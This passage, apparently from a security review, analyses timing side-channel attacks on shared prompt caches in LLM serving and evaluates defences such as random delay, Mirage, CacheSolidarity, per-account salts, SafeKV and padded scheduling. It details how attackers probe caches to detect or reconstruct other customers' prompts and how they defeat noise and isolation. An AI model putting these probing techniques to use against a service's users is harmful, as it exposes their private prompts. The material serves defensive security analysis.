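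A gateway with many customers may be unable to separate them all. Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway that spreads 1,000 customers evenly over 100 workspaces puts ten in each. Two customers picked at random then have only a 0.9% chance of sharing a workspace, but every customer still shares a cache with nine others. A cache hit also reveals more in a small group, because fewer customers could have sent the text.

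These results come from token counts. Sun and colleagues examined response times afterwards and found that detection from them was close to chance, although they had not designed the tests for timing. A shared credential therefore makes a timing leak possible, but these tests do not establish whether anyone can read it through a gateway.

### Which server receives the probe

Large services run many instances of a model, often with separate caches. If a router assigns requests at random to N such instances, a single probe reaches the victim's copy with probability 1/N. If the victim sends the text i times, the probability that at least one copy is on the probe's instance rises to

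1 − (1 − 1/N)^i.

If requests are routed at random among ten instances, the chance that a probe reaches an instance that has cached the victim's prompt is 10% after one victim request and 93% after 25. Gu and colleagues used up to 25 victim requests per probe because routing at some providers appeared to be random. A test with a single victim request could easily have missed the caches at those providers.

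Many routers send requests with matching prefixes to the same server, because customers would otherwise lose most of the savings from caching. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* explains that the company can route a request to a server that has already computed its prefix. The choice depends on a hash of the first tokens and on each machine's load, and requests with a busy prefix can overflow to other machines. An attacker who copies the start of the victim's prompt is therefore more likely to reach the server that holds the victim's cache.

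Sun and Xiao measured the effect with two and four vLLM instances, each on its own L40S GPU with its own cache. They compared round robin, which hands requests to the instances in turn, with a router that looks for the longest cached match. The attacker used the queue-based reading while other traffic ran at a quarter or half of capacity.

| Instances and routing | Text | Advantage at a quarter | Advantage at half |
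|---|---|---|---|
| Two, cache-aware | 1,024 tokens | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Two, cache-aware | 4,096 tokens | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Four, cache-aware | 1,024 tokens | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four, cache-aware | 4,096 tokens | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Two, round robin, one probe | 1,024 tokens | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four, round robin, one probe | 1,024 tokens | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Two, round robin, a probe to each | 1,024 tokens | 0.74 | 0.75 |
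| Four, round robin, a probe to each | 1,024 tokens | 0.41 | 0.34 |

With two instances, round robin cut the advantage roughly in half, as the formula predicts. With four, the probe hit the victim's cached copy in only 13% of trials instead of the expected 25%, so the advantage fell further than the formula predicts. An attacker who sent a probe to every instance recovered much of the lost advantage. The recovery was even greater with 4,096-token texts, where the advantage was 0.62 to 0.84.

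The queue-based reading also requires the attacker's other requests to wait on the same instance as the probe. Under cache-aware routing, the attackers in this experiment first sent texts that only they used, to learn which of their requests went to the same instance. Sun and Xiao did not test instances that share one store of cached text, where a probe could hit on any instance.

Routing can also distort an ordinary timing test. If the router chooses a machine from the first tokens, a probe for the victim's text and a comparison request with different text may go to different machines, one of which may be busier or faster. A test that repeats two fixed prompts may therefore only compare two machines. Using new random text in every trial spreads both kinds of request across the machines.

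Customers can also influence routing. Fireworks accepts a session key that keeps related requests on the same route. If a tester gives the victim and attacker different session keys, a cache miss may mean only that their requests were routed differently. The tester should repeat the trial with the same key for both, since a real attacker might guess or copy the victim's key.

### Distance, jitter and proxies

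Network delay, like delay on the server, hides a cache hit only if it varies. If this variation, called jitter, is independent of the server's, the standard deviations combine as

total = √(server² + network²).

Suppose a cache hit saves 100 milliseconds and response times on the server have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. Without network jitter, d (the time saved divided by the total standard deviation) is 2.0, and an attacker guessing whether a request hit the cache is right 84% of the time if the noise is normally distributed. Jitter of 10 milliseconds lowers d only to 1.96. With 50 milliseconds of jitter, d is 1.41 and the attacker is right 76% of the time. A distant attacker on a steady connection can therefore do better than a nearby one whose connection has more jitter.

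The queue-based reading tolerates far more jitter than Sun and Xiao measured. Responses from the same step typically reached another machine within 0.1 milliseconds of each other. Behind the encrypting proxy, where the attack made more errors, they typically arrived within about 1 millisecond of each other. That is still much shorter than a full step, so the added jitter probably does not explain those errors.

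The order in which requests enter the engine can matter more than jitter in the responses' return. With several front-end servers ahead of one engine, the attacker's requests sometimes arrived out of order. Leaving 30 milliseconds between groups of requests restored the reading at half of capacity. Sun and Xiao did not measure reordering over long-distance connections, so their local-network results do not show that the attack would work across the public internet.

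### Identities and positions to test

The right pairs of identities depend on how customers reach the service.

| Victim and attacker | What the test can establish |
|---|---|
| The same account | Whether the method can detect a hit at all |
| Two end users of one application | Whether the application separates its users in the cache |
| Two workspaces, projects or teams in one organisation | Whether the cache has a boundary below the organisation |
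| Two unrelated organisations, both direct customers | Whether the provider's outer boundary holds |
| Two customers of one gateway, under its credentials | Whether the gateway preserves their identities |
| The same two customers with their own provider keys | Whether separate keys restore isolation |

It is easy to overlook end users who share a provider account. Suppose a software company serves 200 clinics through one account. Even if the provider never shares caches between organisations, as promised, all 200 clinics can share one because they use the same account. A clinic employee can probe the cache with only a login to the application, whose fixed instructions already supply the start of the prompt. The application probably doesn't show users token counts, so the test has to measure response times through the application. Testing the provider's API directly would miss the application's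 own delays and any limits on what users can type.

Documented boundaries need testing too. *KeyPooling* reports that at one unnamed provider, requests from two teams showed 832 more cached tokens than the usual background when both used the same new conversation identifier. The study did not vary the identifier, so it reports only an association, but a test that gave each team its own identifier might have missed the effect. Each pair also needs testing in both directions, because routing may let B read A's cached entries without letting A read B's. Gateways may switch to another credential when a request fails, so the test should include retries and fallback routes.

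Timing tests should place the attacker in at least two positions. The first is a rented machine in the provider's region, which is a strong but realistic position because anyone can pay for one. Fahey, for example, measured from a cloud data centre in Virginia. The second is an ordinary connection through whatever proxy, gateway or application the customers use. Comparing both with a measurement on the server's own network shows how much of the signal the network removes.

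## Noise, delay and isolation as security controls

If a server fails a timing test, its operator can make cache hits harder to recognise or stop customers from reusing each other's cached text. Many proposed defences try to hide the hits, because that would preserve the savings from sharing a cache. Most of these defences were designed against an attacker who times one response, and they work much less well against one who waits until the server is lightly loaded or observes the queue.

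### What a dependable control has to do

A control has to work at the worst moment for the victim, because the attacker chooses when to probe. The operator must be able to set the control's strength, and an attacker must not be able to defeat it by waiting or by averaging several readings.

Other customers' traffic meets none of these conditions, because the operator doesn't control it and an attacker can wait for a lull or read the queue. Sun and Xiao therefore call a mechanism secure only if the attacker's advantage stays small under every workload, including an otherwise idle engine. An operator could keep the server busy at night with artificial requests, but they would use up the capacity that caching is meant to save.

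Operators can control eviction more easily than traffic, for example by deleting a customer's cached text at the end of each session. In Addagada's simulation, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 19.5% for a modelled PromptPeek attack and to 9.8% for a modelled InputSnatch attack. An attacker can still probe while the session is active, but can no longer wait hours for a quiet period.

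### How much random delay would be enough

According to *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015), early proposals to counter timing leaks with random noise set no formal limit on how much information still leaked. Noise can usefully supplement padding, which stretches a computation to a fixed length. In *Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels* (2015), a simple padding loop leaked on its own, but with a timing randomisation step the researchers could no longer tell the two inputs apart. Hiding an entire cache hit with noise is much harder than hiding what still leaks after padding.

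Suppose the server delays every response by an independent random amount. The attacker places k requests in the step before the probe's and k in the step after it, then compares the average arrival times of the two groups. If the text is not in the cache, the later group falls behind by an extra s milliseconds. For normally distributed (Gaussian) delays with a standard deviation of σ, Sun and Xiao prove that the attacker's advantage is at least

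2Φ(s / (2 × √(σₑ² + 2σ²/k))) − 1,

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the engine's own noise.

With σ = 20 milliseconds, one request on each side and a shift of one full step (156 milliseconds on an L40S GPU), the difference between the two arrival times has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or 28.3 milliseconds, ignoring the engine's own noise. Dividing 156 by twice that gives 2.76, so the advantage is at least 2Φ(2.76) − 1 = 0.994, which means the attacker is right at least 99.7% of the time.

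The next table shows how much delay an operator would need to hold this attacker's advantage to 0.1, based on the same proof and again without engine noise. The Gaussian columns give standard deviations, and the exponential column gives the mean delay.

| Shift in the queue | Gaussian, 1 request on each side | Gaussian, 8 on each side | Exponential, 8 on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 ms (hit on 1,024 tokens) | 0.19 s | 0.55 s | 2.6 s |
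| 156 ms (one full step) | 0.44 s | 1.2 s | 5.9 s |

Gaussian noise would add more delay than the table suggests. A server can't send a response before it is ready, so the average delay would have to be two or three standard deviations. Exponential delays work badly because many of them are very short. In a group of eight responses, the shortest delay is on average only an eighth of the mean, so an attacker can remove most of the noise by comparing the earliest response from each group.

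Sun and Xiao also added exponential delays to recordings from an idle vLLM engine. Against an attacker who averaged the arrival times, the mean delay had to be 9 to 16 times the shift, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, to reduce the advantage to 0.1. For a hit that moves the queue by 69 milliseconds, that is a mean delay of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. Every customer would wait that long on average to hide a saving of 69 milliseconds, so switching off the shared cache would add less delay.

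Addagada reports a much better result for the same 20 milliseconds of Gaussian noise. In the simulation, a hit takes 5 milliseconds and a miss takes 50. The noise cut the success rate of the modelled PromptPeek attack from 100% to 0.3%, or 0.5% according to the paper's text. The attack compares a list of response times with the victim's pattern and succeeds only if the correlation reaches 0.85. With this much noise, the expected correlation is at most about 0.75, even when half of the listed texts are in the cache. The attack fails because of this threshold, but an attacker in the same simulation could still tell a hit from a miss correctly 87% of the time from a single response.

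The modelled InputSnatch attack kept its 100% success rate under the noise. Addagada's simulation tells this attacker directly whether an input is cached, so a delay could not have affected it. The result illustrates that noise does not change which inputs are cached, but it does not measure how well a timing attack works under noise.

Noise of 20 milliseconds helps when the shift is small. On an idle engine, a 256-token hit moved the queue by only 10 milliseconds, and the noise reduced the advantage to 0.67. The attacker could avoid this reduction by choosing request lengths that stretch the shift to a full step. When Sun and Xiao added the same noise to recordings of a loaded server, grouping the responses by arrival time alone gave an advantage of 0.41 to 0.95. Also using the regular interval between steps restored it to at least 0.987 at loads up to half of capacity.

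Other release rules have similar weaknesses. If a server sends responses only at fixed times, such as every 100 milliseconds, an attacker who knows when the engine's steps end can time a request so that a miss finishes just after one release time and a hit finishes early enough to make it. A server can also space out the requests it admits, so that other customers' requests have more time to enter the queue between the attacker's. With requests admitted 20 milliseconds apart, the advantage for 4,096-token texts on a loaded server fell to between 0.69 and 0.84. On an idle server, an attacker whose requests were up to 30 milliseconds apart made no errors, because no other requests arrived in between.

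The proof assumes that the delays are independent. A weaker result covers some correlated Gaussian delays, but Sun and Xiao leave open what happens if a server delays all responses after a certain moment by the same random amount.

### Mirage: delay after suspicious probing

A more targeted defence delays each cache hit until a miss would have been ready. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that this adds a lot of latency because some misses are very slow. To hide a hit from repeated statistical tests, the server may have to make it take almost as long as the slowest misses. That would remove most of the benefit to customers, a reduction in TTFT that one earlier study put at up to 73%.

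*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reduces this overhead by delaying responses only after suspicious probing. Anyone reconstructing an unknown text has to try many continuations of the same opening, so Mirage's gateway counts the different continuations each account sends after an opening marked as sensitive. By default, the first continuation passes without delay, and a second in quick succession locks the opening.

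Once an opening is locked, the gateway applies a minimum response time to both hits and misses. This minimum is the time by which 97% of recent misses of that length would have arrived, plus a 20% margin. The gateway delays every token in the stream by the same amount, because delaying only the first would release the tokens behind it in a burst. After two quick probes, the lock wears off in about 138 seconds if there is no further probing.

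On a 14-billion-parameter model, the defence cut the success rates of three published reconstruction attacks: Early Bird from 92.4% to 0.2%, InputSnatch from 59.4% to 0.4%, and OptiLeak, which like PromptPeek reads the order of responses, from 68.8% to zero. These tests processed one request at a time, which gives the attacker the clearest signal. With up to 16 requests running at once and other customers' traffic in the background, the attack based on response order failed on all 120 targets. Classifiers that used the timing of every token reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.58.

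Mirage also performs well for ordinary customers on a busy server. Yan and Zhang had 64 customers share one sensitive prompt opening at 16 requests per second, close to the server's capacity. The typical TTFT was 542 milliseconds without a defence, 611 with Mirage and 1,858 with a separate cache for each customer. Separate caches made the GPU recompute the same text for each customer, while Mirage let it skip that work and delayed only the delivery.

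The paper's security bound applies only once an opening is locked. It assumes that the gateway counts all of the attacker's guesses under that opening and that the attacker learns nothing more from later tokens than from the timing of the first. Under these conditions, one probe gives the attacker an advantage of at most δ, the remaining difference between the emitted response times of hits and misses. Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06 from a classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.53.

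That estimate of 0.06 is probably too low for larger models. It comes from the smallest model in the study, with 1.8 billion parameters, and a better classifier could find a larger difference. On the 14-billion-parameter model, one classifier reached an AUROC of 0.63, for which the same calculation gives 0.26. (The formula calls for accuracy, but the paper uses AUROC instead.) The 0.06 is therefore a measured minimum for δ on one model, and an attacker may be able to learn more.

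The design also leaves the first probe unprotected. Yan and Zhang accept this because one guess rarely reveals an unpredictable secret. That argument is sound for reconstruction, but a membership test needs only one guess. Each authenticated account has its own count, so an attacker with ten accounts would seem to get ten unprotected probes. An operator can protect the first probe too, but an ordinary customer's first visit then takes 417 milliseconds instead of 150.

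Mirage probably doesn't hide the time savings passed on through the queue, though no published test covers this. It leaves the engine's scheduling unchanged, and the good response times near capacity show that the skipped work benefits requests in the queue. An attacker's own requests behind a probe should benefit too. If they begin with fresh text, they don't fall under the locked opening, so the gateway has no reason to delay them. The attack would be harder on a service that treats every request as sensitive, because the attacker's burst of requests could itself trigger a lock.

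### CacheSolidarity: isolation only when timing is readable

Pennas and colleagues observe that cache hits and misses sometimes can't be distinguished by their timing. In those cases, isolating customers reduces performance without protecting anyone. Their system, CacheSolidarity, therefore has one component that isolates suspicious text and another, the activator, that decides when isolation is necessary.

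The isolating component records which customer created each cached block. Suppose one customer sends a template followed by a name, and a second customer sends the same template with a different name. The second request reuses the template, and the system flags the last block the two requests share. After that, other customers can reuse text up to that block, but not the first customer's continuation of it. An attacker who tries a series of names can therefore get a cache hit only on the first attempt.

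To prepare the activator, the operator measures response times on the given model and hardware at many request rates and prompt lengths. For each combination, the system stores the overlap between the times of hits and misses. While serving, it looks up the overlap for the current request rate and average prompt length, and turns isolation off if the overlap exceeds a threshold. If the operator has not measured that combination, isolation stays on.

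This is safer than relying on load alone because the activator turns isolation back on when traffic falls and timing becomes readable again. The system also keeps flagging blocks while isolation is off, so if an attacker waits for a quiet period, the blocks flagged during the busy one are still flagged.

Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with a separate cache for each customer. They ran this comparison with the threshold at 100%, which keeps isolation on all the time. The gains therefore come from isolating parts of prompts instead of whole customers and don't depend on the activator.

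Using the activator reduces security somewhat, even against an attacker who times only the probe. The best one-shot advantage is 1 minus the overlap, so a threshold of 60% can leave an advantage of up to 0.4 while isolation is off, enough for an attacker to guess right 70% of the time. For latency-sensitive services, Pennas and colleagues recommend thresholds of 20% to 40%. At 30%, the advantage could reach 0.7, and an attacker would guess right 85% of the time.

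A more basic problem is that the stored overlap describes only the probe's own timing. On Sun and Xiao's server at half capacity, the probe's timings for hits and misses on 1,024 tokens overlapped heavily, but an attacker could distinguish the two almost perfectly from the queue. An activator that relied on this overlap could turn isolation off on a server where an attacker can still tell hits from misses.

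An attacker might also be able to turn isolation off deliberately. Pennas and colleagues discuss this risk and rely on a sliding window to ignore brief changes in traffic, but the window in their main experiments lasted only one second. A burst of short requests, which the queue attack already sends, raises the request rate and lowers the average prompt length. Both changes make the activator more likely to switch isolation off. Using the queue attack to do this is untested, and the public code does not include the activator.

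Keeping isolation on also leaves one-off membership tests possible. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not protect a secret in the first block of a prompt or prevent a correct guess on the first try. In their datasets, a language model's first guess was right for 3.24% of prompts on average, but an attacker who already has a particular name or document in mind doesn't need a model to guess it. With isolation always on, Sun and Xiao still detected the first cache hit between customers with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags also leaked information because their position affects how much text a later probe can reuse, which the attacker could detect with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

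### Salts and their cost in reuse

A separate salt for each customer prevents the hit itself, so there is nothing for noise or delay to hide. In Addagada's version, it works as follows:

1. The server identifies the customer and computes a salt from the customer's identity and a secret key.
2. The engine hashes the salt together with the first block of tokens: h₀ = H(salt, tokens 0–15).
3. Because the hashes are chained, the salt also changes those of all later blocks.
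4. If another customer sends the same text, the engine finds no matching hash, computes the text again and stores a second copy.

With per-account salts, an attacker's probe can match only text that the attacker's own account has sent. This protection is equally strong on idle and busy servers, and the attacker gains nothing by waiting or taking more readings. Sun and Xiao conclude that per-account salts leak nothing about shared text, as long as the victim's behaviour does not give it away. For example, if a victim's later requests depend on the content of earlier answers, the timing of those requests could reveal something.

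Each user or group that the operator wants to isolate needs its own salt. If a gateway sends all its customers' requests under one account, those customers share a salt unless the gateway passes a separate isolation key for each. Customers must not be able to choose another customer's salt, so Addagada derives it from a server-side secret. Any storage layer behind the engine must also include the salt in its lookup keys. Sun and Xiao mention a shared store that dropped the salt, so its response times revealed cache hits again.

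Computing the salt adds about 1.3 microseconds to a request. Losing reuse between customers adds far more time, depending on how often each customer repeats the same text. Suppose ten customers each send 100 requests with the same long opening while it stays in the cache. Without salts, only the first of the 1,000 requests has to compute the opening. Giving each customer a salt raises that to ten requests, and the other 990 still hit the cache. If 1,000 customers send one request each, salts turn 999 hits into misses.

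Public datasets also differ widely in how much of their text can be reused. Chu and colleagues found that 31.5% of one collection of multi-turn chats could be reused within a user's own requests and 9.5% between users. In a collection of task prompts, the figures were zero and 63.1%. In their tests, separate caches raised TTFT by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter model. Coding agents mostly reuse their own history, so salts should slow them relatively little. The threefold slowdown in the Mirage experiment is closer to the worst case, where many customers share a long opening on a nearly saturated server.

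### Sharing only part of the cache

An operator can recover some of the lost reuse by salting only the private part of a prompt. Addagada proposes leaving the hashes of a common opening unsalted and adding the customer's salt at the first block that may contain private text. Each block's hash depends on the one before it, so the salt also changes the hashes of all later blocks.

Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens of common instructions and 119 private ones. A new customer's request reuses the cached instructions and computes only the last eight blocks. Addagada estimates a response time of 41.2 milliseconds, against 32.8 for a full cache hit and 149.6 for a full miss, so the customer keeps 93% of the time saved by caching. With 1,500 common tokens and the same total length, the customer keeps 63%. Addagada calculated these figures from earlier timings and did not measure a working system.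 vLLM's salt applies to the whole prompt, so the engine would need an extra setting for where the salt starts to apply.

This removes the timing signal between customers only for the salted part of the prompt, although Addagada writes that it leaves none. An attacker can still test whether somebody has recently used the common opening. This may be harmless for a public template, but a coding assistant's instructions or repository may need protection. Somebody also has to decide where the private text begins. The application that builds the prompt usually has the information to do this, while the engine receives only tokens.

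Chu and colleagues propose SafeKV, a system meant to decide automatically which blocks to share. It keeps each new block private until a detector clears it for sharing. Simple rules look for patterns such as email addresses, then a one-billion-parameter language model checks what the rules didn't catch. If the result is uncertain, the main model checks the text together with the recent conversation. The detector runs in the background, so customers don't wait for it. Compared with complete isolation, SafeKV reduced the extra TTFT by up to 40.6% and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times.

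The security of this approach depends on the detector. Chu and colleagues multiply the error rates of the three stages to estimate how often private text becomes shareable. But the main model checks only the cases the smaller model was unsure about, so it can't correct a confident mistake. When Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV for comparison, it missed about 3% of prompts with secrets, such as "I pick up insulin weekly". Even with a perfect detector, cache hits on public documents would still be visible.

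SafeKV also monitors for suspicious reuse and can make a shared block private again. The paper gives conflicting definitions of suspicious reuse. In one passage it is a sudden rise in the number of different users per hit, and in another it is a persistently low number. Under either definition, the system reacts only after the reuse, which is too late to stop an attacker who needs only one probe.

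### Why a visible benefit is also a signal

Selective sharing and delayed responses both aim to give customers the benefit of each other's cached text without revealing what is in the cache. Sun and Xiao prove that no system can do this with zero leakage. A customer benefits only through something they can observe, such as a faster response or a lower bill. If what they observe depends on whether somebody else has sent a particular text, it reveals information about whether that happened.

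The proof replaces the shared text with fresh text in one account at a time. Suppose k other accounts use the text and no single replacement can change what the observer sees by more than ε, measured as an advantage. After k replacements, nobody else is using the text and the observer's view has changed by at most kε. The average benefit from sharing is therefore at most

R × k × ε,

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible values of the benefit.

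For example, suppose the benefit is a shorter response time, responses take at most one second, and ε is 0.01. Text from one other account can then save the observer at most 10 milliseconds on average, and text from five accounts at most 50. With 100 accounts, the limit is the full second, so the theorem no longer restricts the benefit. The theorem therefore allows a system to share very common text while revealing little about any one account. At ε = 0, the benefit is zero no matter how many accounts use the text.

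The theorem covers customers who stay within the provider's rate limits, because the definition of security has to treat each of them as a possible attacker. It also assumes that the accounts sharing the text don't reveal it through their own later behaviour. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could give the benefit only to customers above the rate limits and hide it from everyone else.

A method from file storage shows how hard it is to share common text safely. The server shares a text only after the number of accounts that have sent it reaches a secret, random threshold. If there are 20 possible thresholds, one probe gives the attacker an advantage of only about 0.05. But an attacker with 20 accounts can make the text shareable by sending it from all of them. If the attacker also knows when the victim will send a request, they can tell whether it hit the cache by timing the requests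 queued behind it.

### The padded design with zero leakage

In principle, a provider can share cached work between accounts and keep the saving for itself without leaking anything. In Sun and Xiao's design, the engine runs alongside a simulated copy of its own scheduler that treats every hit on another account's text as a miss. The copy assigns each step a fixed duration, long enough for any real step with the same number and lengths of requests. The engine skips the cached work but holds the results until the copy's step ends. It also takes rejections, token counts and bills from the copy. Customers therefore see exactly what they would see without sharing between accounts.

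The proof covers a single instance and requires exact release times. It also requires that every real step finish within its assigned duration and that a customer's output not depend on which other requests share the batch. vLLM 0.26 doesn't meet the last requirement. Nobody has built the complete system, but a small experiment with the matrix multiplications of an eight-billion-parameter model shows how precise it would have to be.

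In that experiment, Sun and Xiao released each step's results at a fixed deadline. With no safety margin, the advantage was 0.98, because a hit left the GPU idle, after which it ran faster and missed fewer deadlines. A 2% margin reduced the advantage to 0.55. A 5% margin hid the signal in the first run and made each step 2.3% longer than when the steps ran back to back. In a second run with slightly different calibration, the signal still leaked at margins of 3%, 5% and 7%, with advantages of 0.19 to 0.57, although no step finished late. The remaining signal came from the release timer, whose error changed by about 10 microseconds depending on how long the GPU had been idle.

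Predictive mitigation, an older method, needs less exact timing. The server releases responses on a predicted schedule and lengthens future delays after each wrong prediction. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* warns that these delays can grow without limit. Sun and Xiao applied the method to their recordings. On an idle engine, its most cautious setting kept the attacker's advantage below 0.1 for ordinary hits on 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but responses came 10 to 12 milliseconds later than with salts. On a loaded server, it lowered the advantage to 0.1 in only two of eight cases, with more than half a second of extra delay.

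Padding also adds time when no hits occur. A provider that doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken has to add a pause to every step that might contain a hit. If the uncertainty is between 0.13% and 16% of a step and every step might contain a hit, the pauses use up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds. The GPU is idle during these pauses, which can save energy if the provider locks the GPU's clock speed. Padding might suit an operator with spare capacity and high energy costs.

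Sun and Xiao recommend that providers that need isolation use a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another, and let whichever application or gateway knows the groups set the boundaries. A provider that still wants to share text between groups should make sharing an explicit option and state how much it may leak.
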